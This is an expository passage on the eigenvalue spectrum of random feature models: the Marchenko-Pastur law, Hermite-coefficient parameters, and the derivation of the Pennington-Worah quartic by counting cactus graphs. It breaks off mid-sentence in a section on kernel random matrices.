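# The eigenvalue spectrum of random nonlinear features with one hidden layer: the Pennington-Worah law, Gaussian equivalence and the Marchenko-Pastur limit

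## Random features and the eigenvalues of large random matrices

A random feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights are random and training changes only the output weights. For an input vector x, each hidden neuron computes a feature f(w·x), where w is that neuron's random weight vector and f is a fixed activation function. The output is a weighted sum of these features. Fitting this sum is linear regression, so the model is nonlinear like other neural networks but easier to train.

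Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features in 2007 to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Kernel methods compare data points using a fixed similarity function. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, traces the later theory back to Rahimi and Recht. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, describe the model both as a kernel approximation and as a two-layer network whose first layer has not yet been trained. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) calls the model "fundamentally limited" because its features never adapt to the task.

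Much of the theory concerns the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix when the number of data points, the input dimension and the number of features are all large. In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), Pennington and Worah derived the limiting distribution of these eigenvalues for Gaussian weights and Gaussian data. The distribution depends on the activation function f through only two numbers. For some activation functions, it is the same law that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967 for matrices with no nonlinearity.

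### The feature covariance matrix

Let X be a matrix of size n₀ × m whose m columns are the data points, and let W, of size n₁ × n₀, hold the random weights, one row per neuron. Unless the text states otherwise, all entries of W and X are independent with mean zero and variance one. The random feature matrix is

Y = f(WX/√n₀),

with f acting on each entry separately. Every entry of WX is a sum of n₀ products, and dividing by √n₀ keeps its variance at one. By the central limit theorem each entry of WX/√n₀ is then close to a standard Gaussian variable, so averages of f over a Gaussian turn up throughout the theory.

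Row i of Y lists the values of feature i over the whole data set. The feature covariance matrix

M = YYᵀ/m

has size n₁ × n₁, and its entries are the average products of pairs of features. The Gram matrix YᵀY/m, of size m × m, compares data points instead of features. (Many papers call it the conjugate kernel.) The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a result about one carries over to the other after counting zeros.

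Regression is the most direct reason to care about M. Let y be the vector of target values for the m data points. Ridge regression chooses the output weights β that minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty γ‖β‖². The solution, as Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, write it, is

β = (M + γI)⁻¹ Yy/m.

Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised fit by λ/(λ + γ). It barely changes the fit when λ is much larger than γ and shrinks it nearly to zero when λ is much smaller. The eigenvalues therefore determine how many directions the regression effectively uses.

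The eigenvalues also determine how fast training proceeds. If gradient descent starts from β = 0, with no penalty and very small steps, then after time t, suitably scaled, the fit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to its final value. The fit therefore takes a hundred times as long along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 as along one with eigenvalue 1. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image generators. In its experiments, the training time a generator needed to reach good image quality did not depend on the number of training images, while the time before it began to reproduce those images grew in proportion to their number. The paper explains the gap between these two times with a random feature model, in which the training times are the inverse eigenvalues of the feature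 correlation matrix.

With steps of finite size, the largest eigenvalue also matters. In Davis and Drusvyatskiy's analysis (*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, 2025), the safe step length for gradient descent is inversely proportional to it. A large top eigenvalue therefore forces short steps, and many of them are needed when the smallest eigenvalue is small. The number of steps grows with the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Pennington and Worah had the same concern about networks at initialisation. When a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the layer stretches the data along a few directions, and they wrote that this form of poor conditioning is "likely to derail or impede learning".

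### Which sizes go to infinity

The eigenvalues of a random matrix are random, and simple statements about them hold only in a limit. The model has three sizes: the input dimension n₀, the number of features n₁ and the number of data points m. The limit depends on which of these grow.

Classical statistics fixes the number of features and lets the number of samples grow. By the law of large numbers, M then converges to the true covariance matrix of the features. Kernel theory instead fixes the data set and lets the width of the hidden layer go to infinity. YᵀY/n₁ then converges to a deterministic kernel matrix, whose entries are averages over the random weights.

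The proportional limit sends all three sizes to infinity together, with

n₀/m → φ and n₀/n₁ → ψ,

so that n₁/m → φ/ψ. Pennington and Worah chose it because successful networks tend to have many parameters and many training samples, often in roughly similar numbers. In this limit neither kind of randomness averages out. Each single entry of M still settles down, with an error of order 1/√m. But there are n₁² such errors, and together they move the eigenvalues by an amount that does not shrink. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, call the effect "high-dimensional noise" and point out that an analysis of infinite width alone misses it.

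The histogram of the n₁ eigenvalues of M approaches a fixed shape as the matrix grows. More precisely, the random distribution that puts mass 1/n₁ at each eigenvalue converges to a fixed probability distribution, called the limiting spectral distribution. A single eigenvalue has a vanishing share of the mass, so it can stay far from all the others without affecting the limit. Such an eigenvalue is called an outlier, and the region that contains nearly all the rest is called the bulk.

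### Moments and the Stieltjes transform

One of the two main ways to find a limiting spectral distribution in random matrix theory is to compute its moments. The k-th moment of the histogram is the average of λᵏ over the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of Mᵏ divided by n₁. A trace is a sum of products of matrix entries, so computing its expectation reduces to counting the products whose expected contribution does not vanish. The first moment is easy to compute because the trace of M divided by n₁ is the average squared entry of Y, which tends to the mean of f² under a Gaussian. The counting becomes hard for higher moments, which involve products of many entries.

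The other route uses the Stieltjes transform. For a distribution μ and a complex number z off the real line, it is

g(z) = ∫ μ(dx)/(x − z).

For the histogram of M, the integral is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of M, which equals the trace of (M − zI)⁻¹ divided by n₁. The matrix (M − zI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of M. At z = −γ it is the matrix that appears in ridge regression, so error formulas for random features tend to involve g rather than the density.

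The transform determines the distribution. At z = x₀ + iε, the imaginary part of 1/(x − z) is ε/((x − x₀)² + ε²), a bump around x₀ with width about ε and area π. The imaginary part of g, divided by π, is therefore the spectrum blurred at scale ε. Removing the blur gives the inversion formula for the density ρ:

ρ(x₀) = (1/π) · lim Im g(x₀ + iε), as ε falls to 0.

Speicher's *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) prove the formula in this way, with the blur as a convolution with a Cauchy distribution. The moments are in the transform as well. For large z,

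g(z) = −1/z − m₁/z² − m₂/z³ − …,

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the moments.

The transform g has x − z in the denominator here, as in Benigni and Péché's *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices* (2019). Pennington and Worah use z − x instead, so their transform G is −g and their inversion formula has a minus sign.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The reference point for everything that follows is a matrix with no structure. Let Z have n rows and m columns of independent entries with mean zero and variance one, and let n/m tend to c. The limiting spectral distribution of ZZᵀ/m is the Marchenko-Pastur law with shape parameter c. Its density is

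ρ(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx) for a ≤ x ≤ b,

with edges a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)². When c exceeds 1 the matrix has more rows than its rank allows. Then n − m eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the law has an atom at zero with mass 1 − 1/c in addition to the density. If the entries have variance σ² instead of one, all eigenvalues scale by σ².

The law follows from a short argument that removes one column at a time; Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, gives a compact version. Let S = ZZᵀ/m, let R = (S − zI)⁻¹ be its resolvent, and let v be one column of Z. Since SR − zR = I, taking traces and dividing by n gives

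(1/n) · Σ vᵀRv/m − z g = 1,

where the sum runs over the m columns. The difficulty is that R depends on v. Let R′ be the resolvent of S with that column left out. The Sherman-Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes when a matrix gains a rank-one term, gives

vᵀRv/m = q/(1 + q), with q = vᵀR′v/m.

Now v and R′ are independent, so q is close to its average over v, the trace of R′ divided by m. Leaving out one column barely changes the trace, and q is therefore close to cg. Each of the m terms in the sum becomes cg/(1 + cg), and since m/n tends to 1/c, the trace identity turns into g/(1 + cg) − zg = 1. Clearing the fraction leaves

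c z g² + (z + c − 1) g + 1 = 0.

This is a quadratic equation in g with discriminant (z − a)(z − b). The discriminant is negative between a and b, so g has an imaginary part, from which the inversion formula gives the density above. The argument does not require the entries to be Gaussian.

The same equation gives the moments without integration. Substituting the expansion of g for large z produces a recursion for the moments, and the first three are 1, 1 + c and 1 + 3c + c². For c = 1, the support is [0, 4], the density simplifies to √(4/x − 1)/(2π), and the first three moments are the Catalan numbers 1, 2 and 5. The next is 14. Real matrices approach the limit quickly as their size grows. The exact formulas in Rice give expected second and third moments of 2.01 and about 5.06 for a Gaussian matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns.

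The true covariance matrix of the rows of Z is the identity, with every eigenvalue equal to 1. All the spread in the Marchenko-Pastur law is sampling noise:

| Rows per column, c | Support of the density | Mass at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | none |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.75 |

Even with a hundred data points per feature, the eigenvalues are off by up to about 20 per cent in either direction. The condition number is 9 with four data points per feature, and it grows without bound as c approaches 1.

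The feature matrix Y need not obey this law with c = φ/ψ, because its entries are not all independent. They have equal variance, and entries that share neither a row nor a column are independent, but entries in the same row share a row of W, and entries in the same column share a column of X. Kanazawa stresses that each entry of WX/√n₀ is nearly Gaussian on its own, but the whole matrix does not approach one with independent entries. For example, take the linear case f(x) = x with 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points. The matrix WX has rank at most 500, so at least half of the eigenvalues of M are zero. If the entries of Y were independent, c would be 0.25 and the eigenvalues would lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25. For a nonlinear f, where the spectrum falls between these two cases depends on how much of f is linear, which can be measured using Hermite polynomials.

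### Hermite polynomials and the two parameters

From here on ξ stands for a standard Gaussian variable. The normalised Hermite polynomials begin

h₀(x) = 1, h₁(x) = x, h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6,

and there is one of every degree. Under a Gaussian they behave like perpendicular unit vectors: the mean of hⱼ(ξ)hₖ(ξ) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any function f for which f(ξ)² has a finite mean has an expansion

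f = a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where aₖ is the mean of f(ξ)hₖ(ξ),

and the mean of f(ξ)² equals the sum of all the squared coefficients, as in Pythagoras' theorem.

The coefficient a₀ is the mean of f(ξ). If it is not zero, Y contains a₀ times an all-ones matrix, which adds a single eigenvalue of about a₀²n₁ to M. For the ReLU function max(x, 0), the most common activation function, a₀² is 1/(2π), and a layer of 3,000 neurons has one eigenvalue near 480 while the bulk stays of order one. The eigenvalues sum to about n₁/2, which is only about π times the largest one, however wide the layer. The ratio of the sum to the largest eigenvalue is the stable rank of Y, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that it stays bounded at Gaussian initialisation for a broad range of activation functions. Benigni and Péché remark that a single eigenvalue does not change the limiting spectral distribution. Subtracting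 the mean from f removes this eigenvalue, and from now on f is centred, meaning that a₀ = 0.

For a centred f, define

θ₁ = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …, the mean of f(ξ)²,

θ₂ = a₁², the square of the mean of f′(ξ).

The two descriptions of θ₂ agree because integration by parts against the Gaussian density shows that a₁, the mean of ξf(ξ), equals the mean of f′(ξ). a₁ is also the slope of the straight line that best fits f when inputs are Gaussian, which can differ from the slope at the origin. For example, tanh has slope 1 at zero, but Liao and Mahoney compute a₁ ≈ 0.606 for it, because tanh flattens out over the range where Gaussian inputs fall.

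So θ₁ is the total variance of a feature, and θ₂ is the part that a linear function accounts for. Therefore θ₂ never exceeds θ₁, and the two are equal only when f is linear. Dividing f by √θ₁ sets the total variance to 1 and divides every eigenvalue of M by θ₁, so θ₁ and θ₂ affect the shape of the spectrum only through the ratio θ₂/θ₁.

*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) lists the first two coefficients of the ReLU as a₀ = 1/√(2π) and a₁ = 1/2. The mean of the ReLU's square is 1/2, since half of all Gaussian inputs are negative and contribute nothing. Subtracting the squared mean, a₀², gives θ₁ = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. Since θ₂ = a₁² = 1/4, the ratio θ₂/θ₁ is about 0.733. Nearly three quarters of the variance of a ReLU feature is therefore linear, and most of the rest belongs to h₂. For the absolute value, every odd coefficient is zero by symmetry, including a₁,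 so θ₂ = 0. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) works out the whole expansion. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Function, after centring | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₂/θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(x) | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.93 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 1/4 for negative x | 0.442 | 0.391 | 0.884 |
| ReLU | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.733 |
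| x³ | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Absolute value | 0.363 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pennington and Worah write η for θ₁ and ζ for θ₂. They joined several of these cases into one family of piecewise linear functions, which runs from the identity through the leaky ReLU and the ReLU to the absolute value, with θ₁ held at 1 while θ₂ falls from 1 to 0. Mei and Montanari instead split the variance into μ₁², which equals θ₂, and μ⋆², which equals the nonlinear remainder θ₁ − θ₂. The symbols θ₁ and θ₂ are Benigni and Péché's, and Piccolo and Schröder (2021) also use them in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*.

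Functions with θ₂ = 0 have zero mean derivative. Every even function has this property, because its slopes at x and −x cancel. Some odd functions do too, such as x³ − 3x and a bounded example that Pennington and Worah build from the error function. When the input to any of these functions is Gaussian, the output is uncorrelated with it. The eigenvalue distribution of M then converges to the Marchenko-Pastur law, even though the entries of Y are dependent. With 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, half of the eigenvalues are zero for the identity function, whereas nearly all of them lie between 0.25 and 2.25 for the absolute value, centred and scaled to θ₁ = 1.

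## 2017: the limiting spectrum for Gaussian weights and data

The derivation of the Marchenko-Pastur law removes one column v at a time and relies on v being independent of all the other columns. The columns of the feature matrix Y are not independent, because the column for each data point x is f(Wx/√n₀) and every column contains the same W. The resolvent R′ of the matrix without the removed column therefore still depends on W. Removing rows fails in the same way because all rows share X.

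When f is linear, Y is the product WX/√n₀, and random matrix theory has methods for products of independent matrices. Applying a nonlinear f to each entry destroys this product structure. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by holding the data matrix X fixed. The rows of Y are then independent draws of one random vector, and they proved that the spectrum approaches that of an ordinary sample covariance matrix. Its population covariance is an m × m matrix Φ, whose entries average the product of two data points' features over the random weights. The result holds for any data matrix of bounded norm, but computing a spectrum from it still requires Φ.

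Pennington and Worah also treated X as random, giving both the weight and data matrices Gaussian entries. Φ then no longer appears in the result, and the limiting spectrum is determined by a polynomial equation that depends on f only through θ₁ and θ₂.

### The theorem

Let W and X be independent of each other, each with independent standard Gaussian entries. Let f(ξ) have mean zero, and let every power of f(ξ) have a finite mean. (If the entries of WX/√n₀ have standard deviation τ instead of one, f(τx) takes the place of f(x) in θ₁ and θ₂.) In the proportional limit, Pennington and Worah's theorem gives the transform G = −g through an auxiliary power series P(t):

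G(z) = (ψ/z) P(1/(zψ)) + (1 − ψ)/z,

where P solves

P = 1 + (θ₁ − θ₂)tAB + θ₂tAB/(1 − θ₂tAB),

with A = 1 + φ(P − 1) and B = 1 + ψ(P − 1).

Eliminating P leaves one equation for g. Piccolo and Schröder write it out in full; it becomes shorter with c = φ/ψ, u = 1 + zg and v = 1 − cu:

u = θ₁gv − (θ₂/ψ)guv + (θ₂(θ₁ − θ₂)/ψ)g²v².

Both u and v are linear in g, so the last term has degree four and the equation is a quartic. The quantity v is −z times the Stieltjes transform of the Gram matrix YᵀY/m, and 1 − u is −z times the transform of M.

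Piccolo and Schröder warn that more than one of the quartic's four roots may have a positive imaginary part. Only one root is analytic in the whole upper half-plane and behaves like −1/z for large z. To plot the density, one can start at a large z, where this root is easy to recognise, follow it continuously down to the real axis, and apply the inversion formula there.

### The second moment by hand

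The proof computes moments. The second moment already contains the main idea, and it takes only a few lines. Writing Y(i,μ) for the entry of Y in row i and column μ,

(1/n₁) tr M² = (1/(n₁m²)) Σ Y(i,μ) Y(j,μ) Y(j,ν) Y(i,ν),

where the sum runs over all rows i and j and all columns μ and ν. Each term is a closed walk from i to μ, on to j, on to ν and back to i. One can draw it as a graph with a vertex for each distinct index and an edge for each factor. The mean of the term depends on which indices coincide.

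**When the rows coincide (i = j)**, the term is Y(i,μ)²Y(i,ν)², which corresponds to two double edges that meet at vertex i. Its mean tends to θ₁². There are about n₁m² such terms, so they contribute θ₁² after division by n₁m².

**When the columns coincide (μ = ν)**, the mean is again θ₁², but there are only about n₁²m terms. They contribute θ₁²n₁/m, which tends to θ₁²φ/ψ.

**When all four indices differ**, the graph is a square, and the four entries sit at the corners of a rectangle in Y. The mean of their product would be zero if the entries of Y were independent. Its leading term comes from the linear part a₁x of f. With f replaced by a₁x, each entry is a₁/√n₀ times the sum of W(i,l)X(l,μ) over the inner index l, so the product of four entries has four inner indices. Row i of W occurs in two of the factors, and the mean vanishes unless their inner indices agree. The same holds for row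 j and for the two columns of X, so all four inner indices must be equal. That leaves n₀ choices, each with mean one, and the mean of the product is a₁⁴n₀/n₀² = θ₂²/n₀. The higher Hermite terms of f need more matching inner indices, and their contribution is smaller by at least another factor of n₀.

A mean of θ₂²/n₀ is tiny, but there are about n₁²m² such terms. Together they contribute θ₂²n₁/n₀, which tends to θ₂²/ψ.

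If both the rows and the columns coincide, only n₁m terms remain. Each has the mean of f(ξ)⁴, and their contribution vanishes like 1/m. The result is

m₂ = θ₁²(1 + φ/ψ) + θ₂²/ψ.

The part of m₂ with θ₁ is the second moment for a matrix with independent entries of variance θ₁, and the term θ₂²/ψ is the whole effect of the dependence between entries. With φ = ψ = θ₁ = 1, m₂ is 2 for the absolute value, about 2.54 for the ReLU and 3 for a linear f.

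The dependence matters more when a layer is wider than its input, because 1/ψ = n₁/n₀. In the earlier example with 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, the variance of the eigenvalues is 0.25 + 2(θ₂/θ₁)² when f is scaled so that θ₁ = 1. This is 0.25 for the absolute value, 1.33 for the ReLU and 2.25 for the identity.

### Which graphs survive in the higher moments

For the k-th moment, the trace expands into products of 2k entries,

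Y(i₁,μ₁) Y(i₂,μ₁) Y(i₂,μ₂) Y(i₃,μ₂) … Y(iₖ,μₖ) Y(i₁,μₖ),

with a prefactor 1/(n₁mᵏ). If all indices differ, the graph is a polygon with 2k corners, alternately rows and columns. Whenever two row indices or two column indices coincide, two corners of the polygon merge. A row corner never merges with a column corner.

In the merged graphs that matter, the polygon has become a tree-like arrangement of smaller cycles. Two cycles share at most one vertex, and every edge belongs to exactly one cycle, with a double edge counting as a cycle of length 2. Pennington and Worah call these graphs admissible; Benigni and Péché point out that combinatorialists call them cactus graphs.

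In such a graph the mean of the product splits, to leading order, into one factor per cycle. A cycle of length 2 is a single entry squared, so its factor is θ₁, and every Hermite term of f contributes to it. A cycle of length 2q with q > 1 consists of 2q different entries. As with the square, only the linear part of f survives, and all inner indices around the cycle must agree. The factor is

θ₂^q · n₀^(1−q).

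Pennington and Worah derived the same factors differently. The longer version of their paper introduces a new integration variable for each edge of the graph, through the Fourier representation of the constraint Z = WX. Since all entries are Gaussian, they could integrate out X and then W exactly. This left a determinant raised to the power −n₀/2, so only small values of the new variables matter when n₀ is large. They expanded the logarithm of the determinant for small values, and the terms of the expansion correspond to closed walks on the graph. A walk that misses an edge contributes nothing, because the integral for that edge reduces to the Gaussian mean of f, which is zero. The leading term comes from the walk that goes once around the cycle, and each edge contributes the mean of ξf(ξ), which is a₁. For a cycle of length 2 they needed no expansion, and the integral is the mean of f(ξ)².

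Counting powers of n shows why only trees of cycles contribute in the limit. Since n₀, n₁ and m are all proportional, n can stand for any of them. A tree made of r cycles has 2k − (r − 1) vertices, so there are about n^(2k−r+1) ways to assign the indices. The factors of its cycles multiply to order n^(r−k), and the prefactor is of order n^(−k−1). The exponents add up to zero, so every such tree makes a contribution of order 1. In any other graph, some merger removes a vertex without creating a new cycle, which reduces the contribution by a factor of n. There are many more of these graphs than trees of cycles, but for a fixed k their number does not grow with n, so their total contribution vanishes in the limit.

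With the ratios of the sizes included, a tree of cycles with 2k edges contributes

θ₁^b · θ₂^(k−b) · ψ^(p+1−k) · φ^r′,

where b is the number of cycles of length 2, p the number of mergers between rows and r′ the number of mergers between columns.

For k = 3 the polygon is a hexagon, and there are twelve trees of cycles. The hexagon itself, with nothing merged, contributes θ₂³/ψ². Merging one pair of rows or one pair of columns can be done in six ways, and each leaves a square attached to a double edge. The remaining five graphs consist of three double edges. Adding everything up gives

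m₃ = θ₁³(1 + 3c + c²) + 3θ₁θ₂²(φ + ψ)/ψ² + θ₂³/ψ².

The first term is the third moment of the Marchenko-Pastur law, scaled by θ₁³. For φ = ψ = θ₁ = 1 the formula becomes 5 + 6θ₂² + θ₂³.

### From the graphs to the quartic

A recursion can count all the graphs at once, which is easier than listing them. Let P(t) be the generating function of the trees of cycles. Each graph with 2k edges adds tᵏ times its powers of θ₁, θ₂, φ and ψ, with a factor ψ for each merger between rows and a factor φ for each merger between columns. The graph with no edges adds 1.

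In any graph with at least one edge, the first edge of the walk lies on a cycle of length 2q, with q row vertices and q column vertices. Each vertex of this cycle either has nothing else attached, which gives a factor of 1, or has another tree of cycles attached. Attaching a tree requires one merger, so the two possibilities add up to A = 1 + φ(P − 1) at a column vertex and B = 1 + ψ(P − 1) at a row vertex. The cycle and everything attached to it therefore give (tAB)^q, times θ₁ if q = 1 and times θ₂^q if q > 1.

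Write s = tAB. Summing over q gives

P = 1 + θ₁s + θ₂²s² + θ₂³s³ + …

If the second term were θ₂s, this would be a geometric series. Splitting θ₁s into (θ₁ − θ₂)s and θ₂s gives

P = 1 + (θ₁ − θ₂)s + θ₂s/(1 − θ₂s),

which is the equation in the theorem. The separate term with θ₁ − θ₂ exists only because a double edge has a different weight from the longer cycles.

To return to g, compare the powers of ψ. The k-th moment is ψ^(1−k) times the coefficient of tᵏ in P. Substituting this into the expansion of g for large z gives −zg = B at t = 1/(zψ), and so u = −ψ(P − 1), v = A and s = −gv/ψ. The equation for P turns into

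u = (θ₁ − θ₂)gv + θ₂gv/(1 + θ₂gv/ψ),

and multiplying by the denominator produces the quartic.

The variable s is also convenient for calculations, since P is an explicit function of s while g is only a root of a quartic. Because t = s/(AB) and z = 1/(ψt), each value of s gives a value of z directly:

z = AB/(ψs).

As s increases from zero, z falls from infinity to a minimum, which is the upper edge of the spectrum. For example, when φ = ψ = θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, z = (1 + s)²/s. The minimum occurs at s = 1, where z = 4, the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law with c = 1.

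### Linear activation functions

If θ₁ = θ₂, then f is linear and the term g²v² vanishes. With θ₁ = 1, what remains is

u = gv(1 − u/ψ),

which is cubic in g. M is now WXXᵀWᵀ/(n₀m), the covariance matrix of a product of two Gaussian matrices, known as a product Wishart matrix. Dupic and Pérez Castillo (2014), in *Spectral density of products of Wishart dilute random matrices. Part I*, had studied products of any number of such matrices with the cavity method from statistical physics. For a product of N matrices they found a polynomial equation of degree N + 1, and for N = 2 it agrees with the cubic above after a change of scale. This was a useful test of the new theorem, because their derivation does not count graphs at all.

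For square matrices the equation simplifies to 1 + zg = z²g³. The moments are 1, 3, 12, 55 and so on, which Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, identify as Fuss-Catalan numbers. In the graph count, every tree of cycles has weight one when φ, ψ, θ₁ and θ₂ are all 1, so the k-th moment is the number of such trees with 2k edges. If θ₂ = 0 instead, only the trees of double edges count, and the moments are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on.

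The ReLU lies between the two. The next table compares the three spectra for φ = ψ = 1, with each function centred and scaled to θ₁ = 1. The recursion gives the values for the ReLU; Penson and Życzkowski give closed formulas for the other two laws.

| Function | Second moment | Third moment | Fourth moment | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| ReLU | 2.54 | 8.62 | 33.7 | 5.77 |
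| Linear | 3 | 12 | 55 | 6.75 |

Linear and nonlinear functions differ more sharply at the lower end of the spectrum. In this square case all three densities become infinite at zero. The density for the linear function grows like x^(−2/3), as Penson and Życzkowski show, and the Marchenko-Pastur density grows like x^(−1/2). Even a slightly nonlinear f has the Marchenko-Pastur exponent, because the quartic implies that g grows like z^(−1/2) for small z whenever θ₂ is less than θ₁. For the ReLU, the density near zero is about 1.3 times the Marchenko-Pastur density.

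### Activation functions with zero mean derivative

If θ₂ = 0, the two terms with θ₂ vanish from the quartic, and u = θ₁gv remains. For θ₁ = 1, writing out u and v gives

czg² + (z + c − 1)g + 1 = 0,

the Marchenko-Pastur equation derived earlier, with shape parameter c = φ/ψ.

(The 2017 conference paper prints this quadratic as zG² + ((1 − ψ/φ)z − 1)G + ψ/φ = 0, and the introduction of Benigni and Péché repeats it. This appears to be a misprint. For large z, G is close to 1/z, and the left side then tends to 1 instead of 0. The coefficient of G should be (1 − z)ψ/φ − 1, which is also what the appendix of the longer version gives when θ₂ = 0.)

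The graphs explain why dependent entries can produce this law. In a matrix with independent centred entries, every cycle longer than 2 has mean zero because each entry in it occurs only once. Only the trees of double edges survive. When θ₂ = 0, the longer cycles in the expansion for Y also vanish in the limit, although the entries of Y remain dependent. The two matrices therefore have the same moments. Benigni and Péché count the trees of k double edges directly. Those with j mergers between columns number

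(1/(j + 1)) · C(k, j) · C(k − 1, j),

where C(k, j) is the binomial coefficient. These are the Narayana numbers, and they are also the coefficients of cʲ in the k-th Marchenko-Pastur moment. For k = 3 they are 1, 3 and 1, as in 1 + 3c + c².

Pennington and Worah described such an f as an isospectral nonlinear transformation, meaning that f(WX) has the same singular value distribution as X. This holds only if the layer is as wide as its input (ψ = 1, meaning that n₁/n₀ tends to 1), because the data covariance matrix XXᵀ/m follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with shape parameter φ, while M has shape parameter φ/ψ. For example, with 500 inputs and 4,000 data points, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/m lie between about 0.42 and 1.83. Passing the data through 1,000 features with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 widens the range to between 0.25 and 2.25. Even when n₁ = n₀, only the eigenvalue distribution is the same, and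 the individual features are still uncorrelated with the inputs.

It is easy to construct functions with θ₂ = 0. Subtracting the mean a₀ and the linear part a₁x from any f leaves one. For the ReLU, where a₁ = 1/2, subtracting x/2 gives |x|/2, so the absolute value is what remains of the ReLU without its linear part. Pennington and Worah plotted four examples, each multiplied by a constant to make θ₁ = 1:

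- √5·exp(−2x²) − 1, a bump that levels off at −1;
- sin(2x) + cos(3x/2) − 2e⁻²x − e^(−9/8), which is neither even nor odd;
- |x| − √(2/π), the centred absolute value;
- (1 − (4/√3)·exp(−x²/2))·erf(x), an odd and bounded function, where erf is the error function.

In the wave-like function, the linear term exactly cancels the mean derivative of sin(2x), which is 2e⁻². In the odd example, the slope is negative near the origin and positive further out, and it averages to zero under the Gaussian.

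Few networks used functions of this kind. Pennington and Worah suggested that these functions might help training. They also conjectured that the Marchenko-Pastur law would still hold with many layers, based on simulations with ten layers.

### The numerical check

To test the theorem for one layer, Pennington and Worah used five members of their piecewise linear family, all with θ₁ = 1:

| Slope for negative x (slope 1 for positive x, before scaling) | θ₂ |
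|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1 |
| 1/4 (leaky ReLU) | 0.884 |
| 0 (ReLU) | 0.733 |
| −1/4 | 0.498 |
| −1 (absolute value) | 0 |

For each function they computed the eigenvalues of random matrices of increasing size and measured the area between the histogram and the predicted density. The plot covers input dimensions from 5 to 5,000. For all five functions the area approaches zero as the dimension grows. (Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose ψ, for which the caption gives 3/2 and the text 1.)

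The check covers the whole range of θ₂/θ₁ but only one shape of function. A second experiment in the same paper, on memorising random targets, also varied the shape. It used random degree-five polynomials with a prescribed ratio θ₁/θ₂, and the training errors fell on the curve predicted from that ratio alone.

### What the proof left open

In 2017, Pennington and Worah identified the limit of each expected moment. Proving that the histogram of a single random matrix converges also requires showing that the moments of that matrix stay close to their expectations and that only one distribution has the limiting moments. Pennington and Worah did not address either point, nor did they bound the error terms in their expansion for a general f. Uniqueness has a short proof. The number of trees of cycles with 2k edges grows no faster than (27/4)ᵏ, so the moments grow at most exponentially, and only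 one distribution can have them. Benigni and Péché gave a version of this argument in 2019, together with a bound on the fluctuations of the moments.

In the conference's published reviews of Pennington and Worah, one referee asked why they had called a statement in the submitted supplement a lemma while also writing that "a proof is still lacking". The longer version of the paper contains a fuller count of the graphs. Later papers treat the Gaussian case as settled. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) and Piccolo and Schröder both credit Pennington and Worah with proving convergence for Gaussian entries.

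The restriction to Gaussian entries is more serious, because the integrals over W and X rely on it at every step. Networks often start from uniformly distributed weights, and real data are not Gaussian. The hand calculation of the square used only means and variances, which suggests that the law might also hold for non-Gaussian entries. But a general f brings in higher moments of the entries, so extending the law requires showing that their effect vanishes.

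The limit also leaves outliers undetermined, so a few eigenvalues could lie beyond the upper edges in the table above.

Counting graphs yields the equation but gives little idea of what kind of matrix has this spectrum. When θ₂ = 0, it is a matrix of independent noise, and when θ₁ = θ₂, it is a product of two Gaussian matrices. *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution* (Péché, 2019) gives a simple model that combines these two for the cases in between.

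## 2017 to 2019: why the nonlinearity acts like a linear map plus noise

Péché's model is a weighted sum of the linear matrix WX/√n₀ and a noise matrix, and the activation function f affects only the weights. Two earlier papers on kernel matrices describe a similar split, and its origin is easier to see in their setting.

### Two results on kernel matrices

A kernel matrix for m data points has entries κ(x·x′/n₀), where x and x′ are data points, n₀ is their dimension and κ is a fixed function. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied such matrices when m and n₀ are both large. If the coordinates of the points are independent with mean zero and variance one, then x·x/n₀ is close to 1 for every point, while x·x′/n₀ is only about 1/√n₀ in size for two different points. The off-diagonal entries therefore depend only on the behaviour of κ near zero, so a Taylor expansion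 can replace κ there.

For the theorem, let the coordinates also have mean zero and slightly more than four finite moments, and let κ have three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near 1. In the proportional limit, the kernel matrix then differs from

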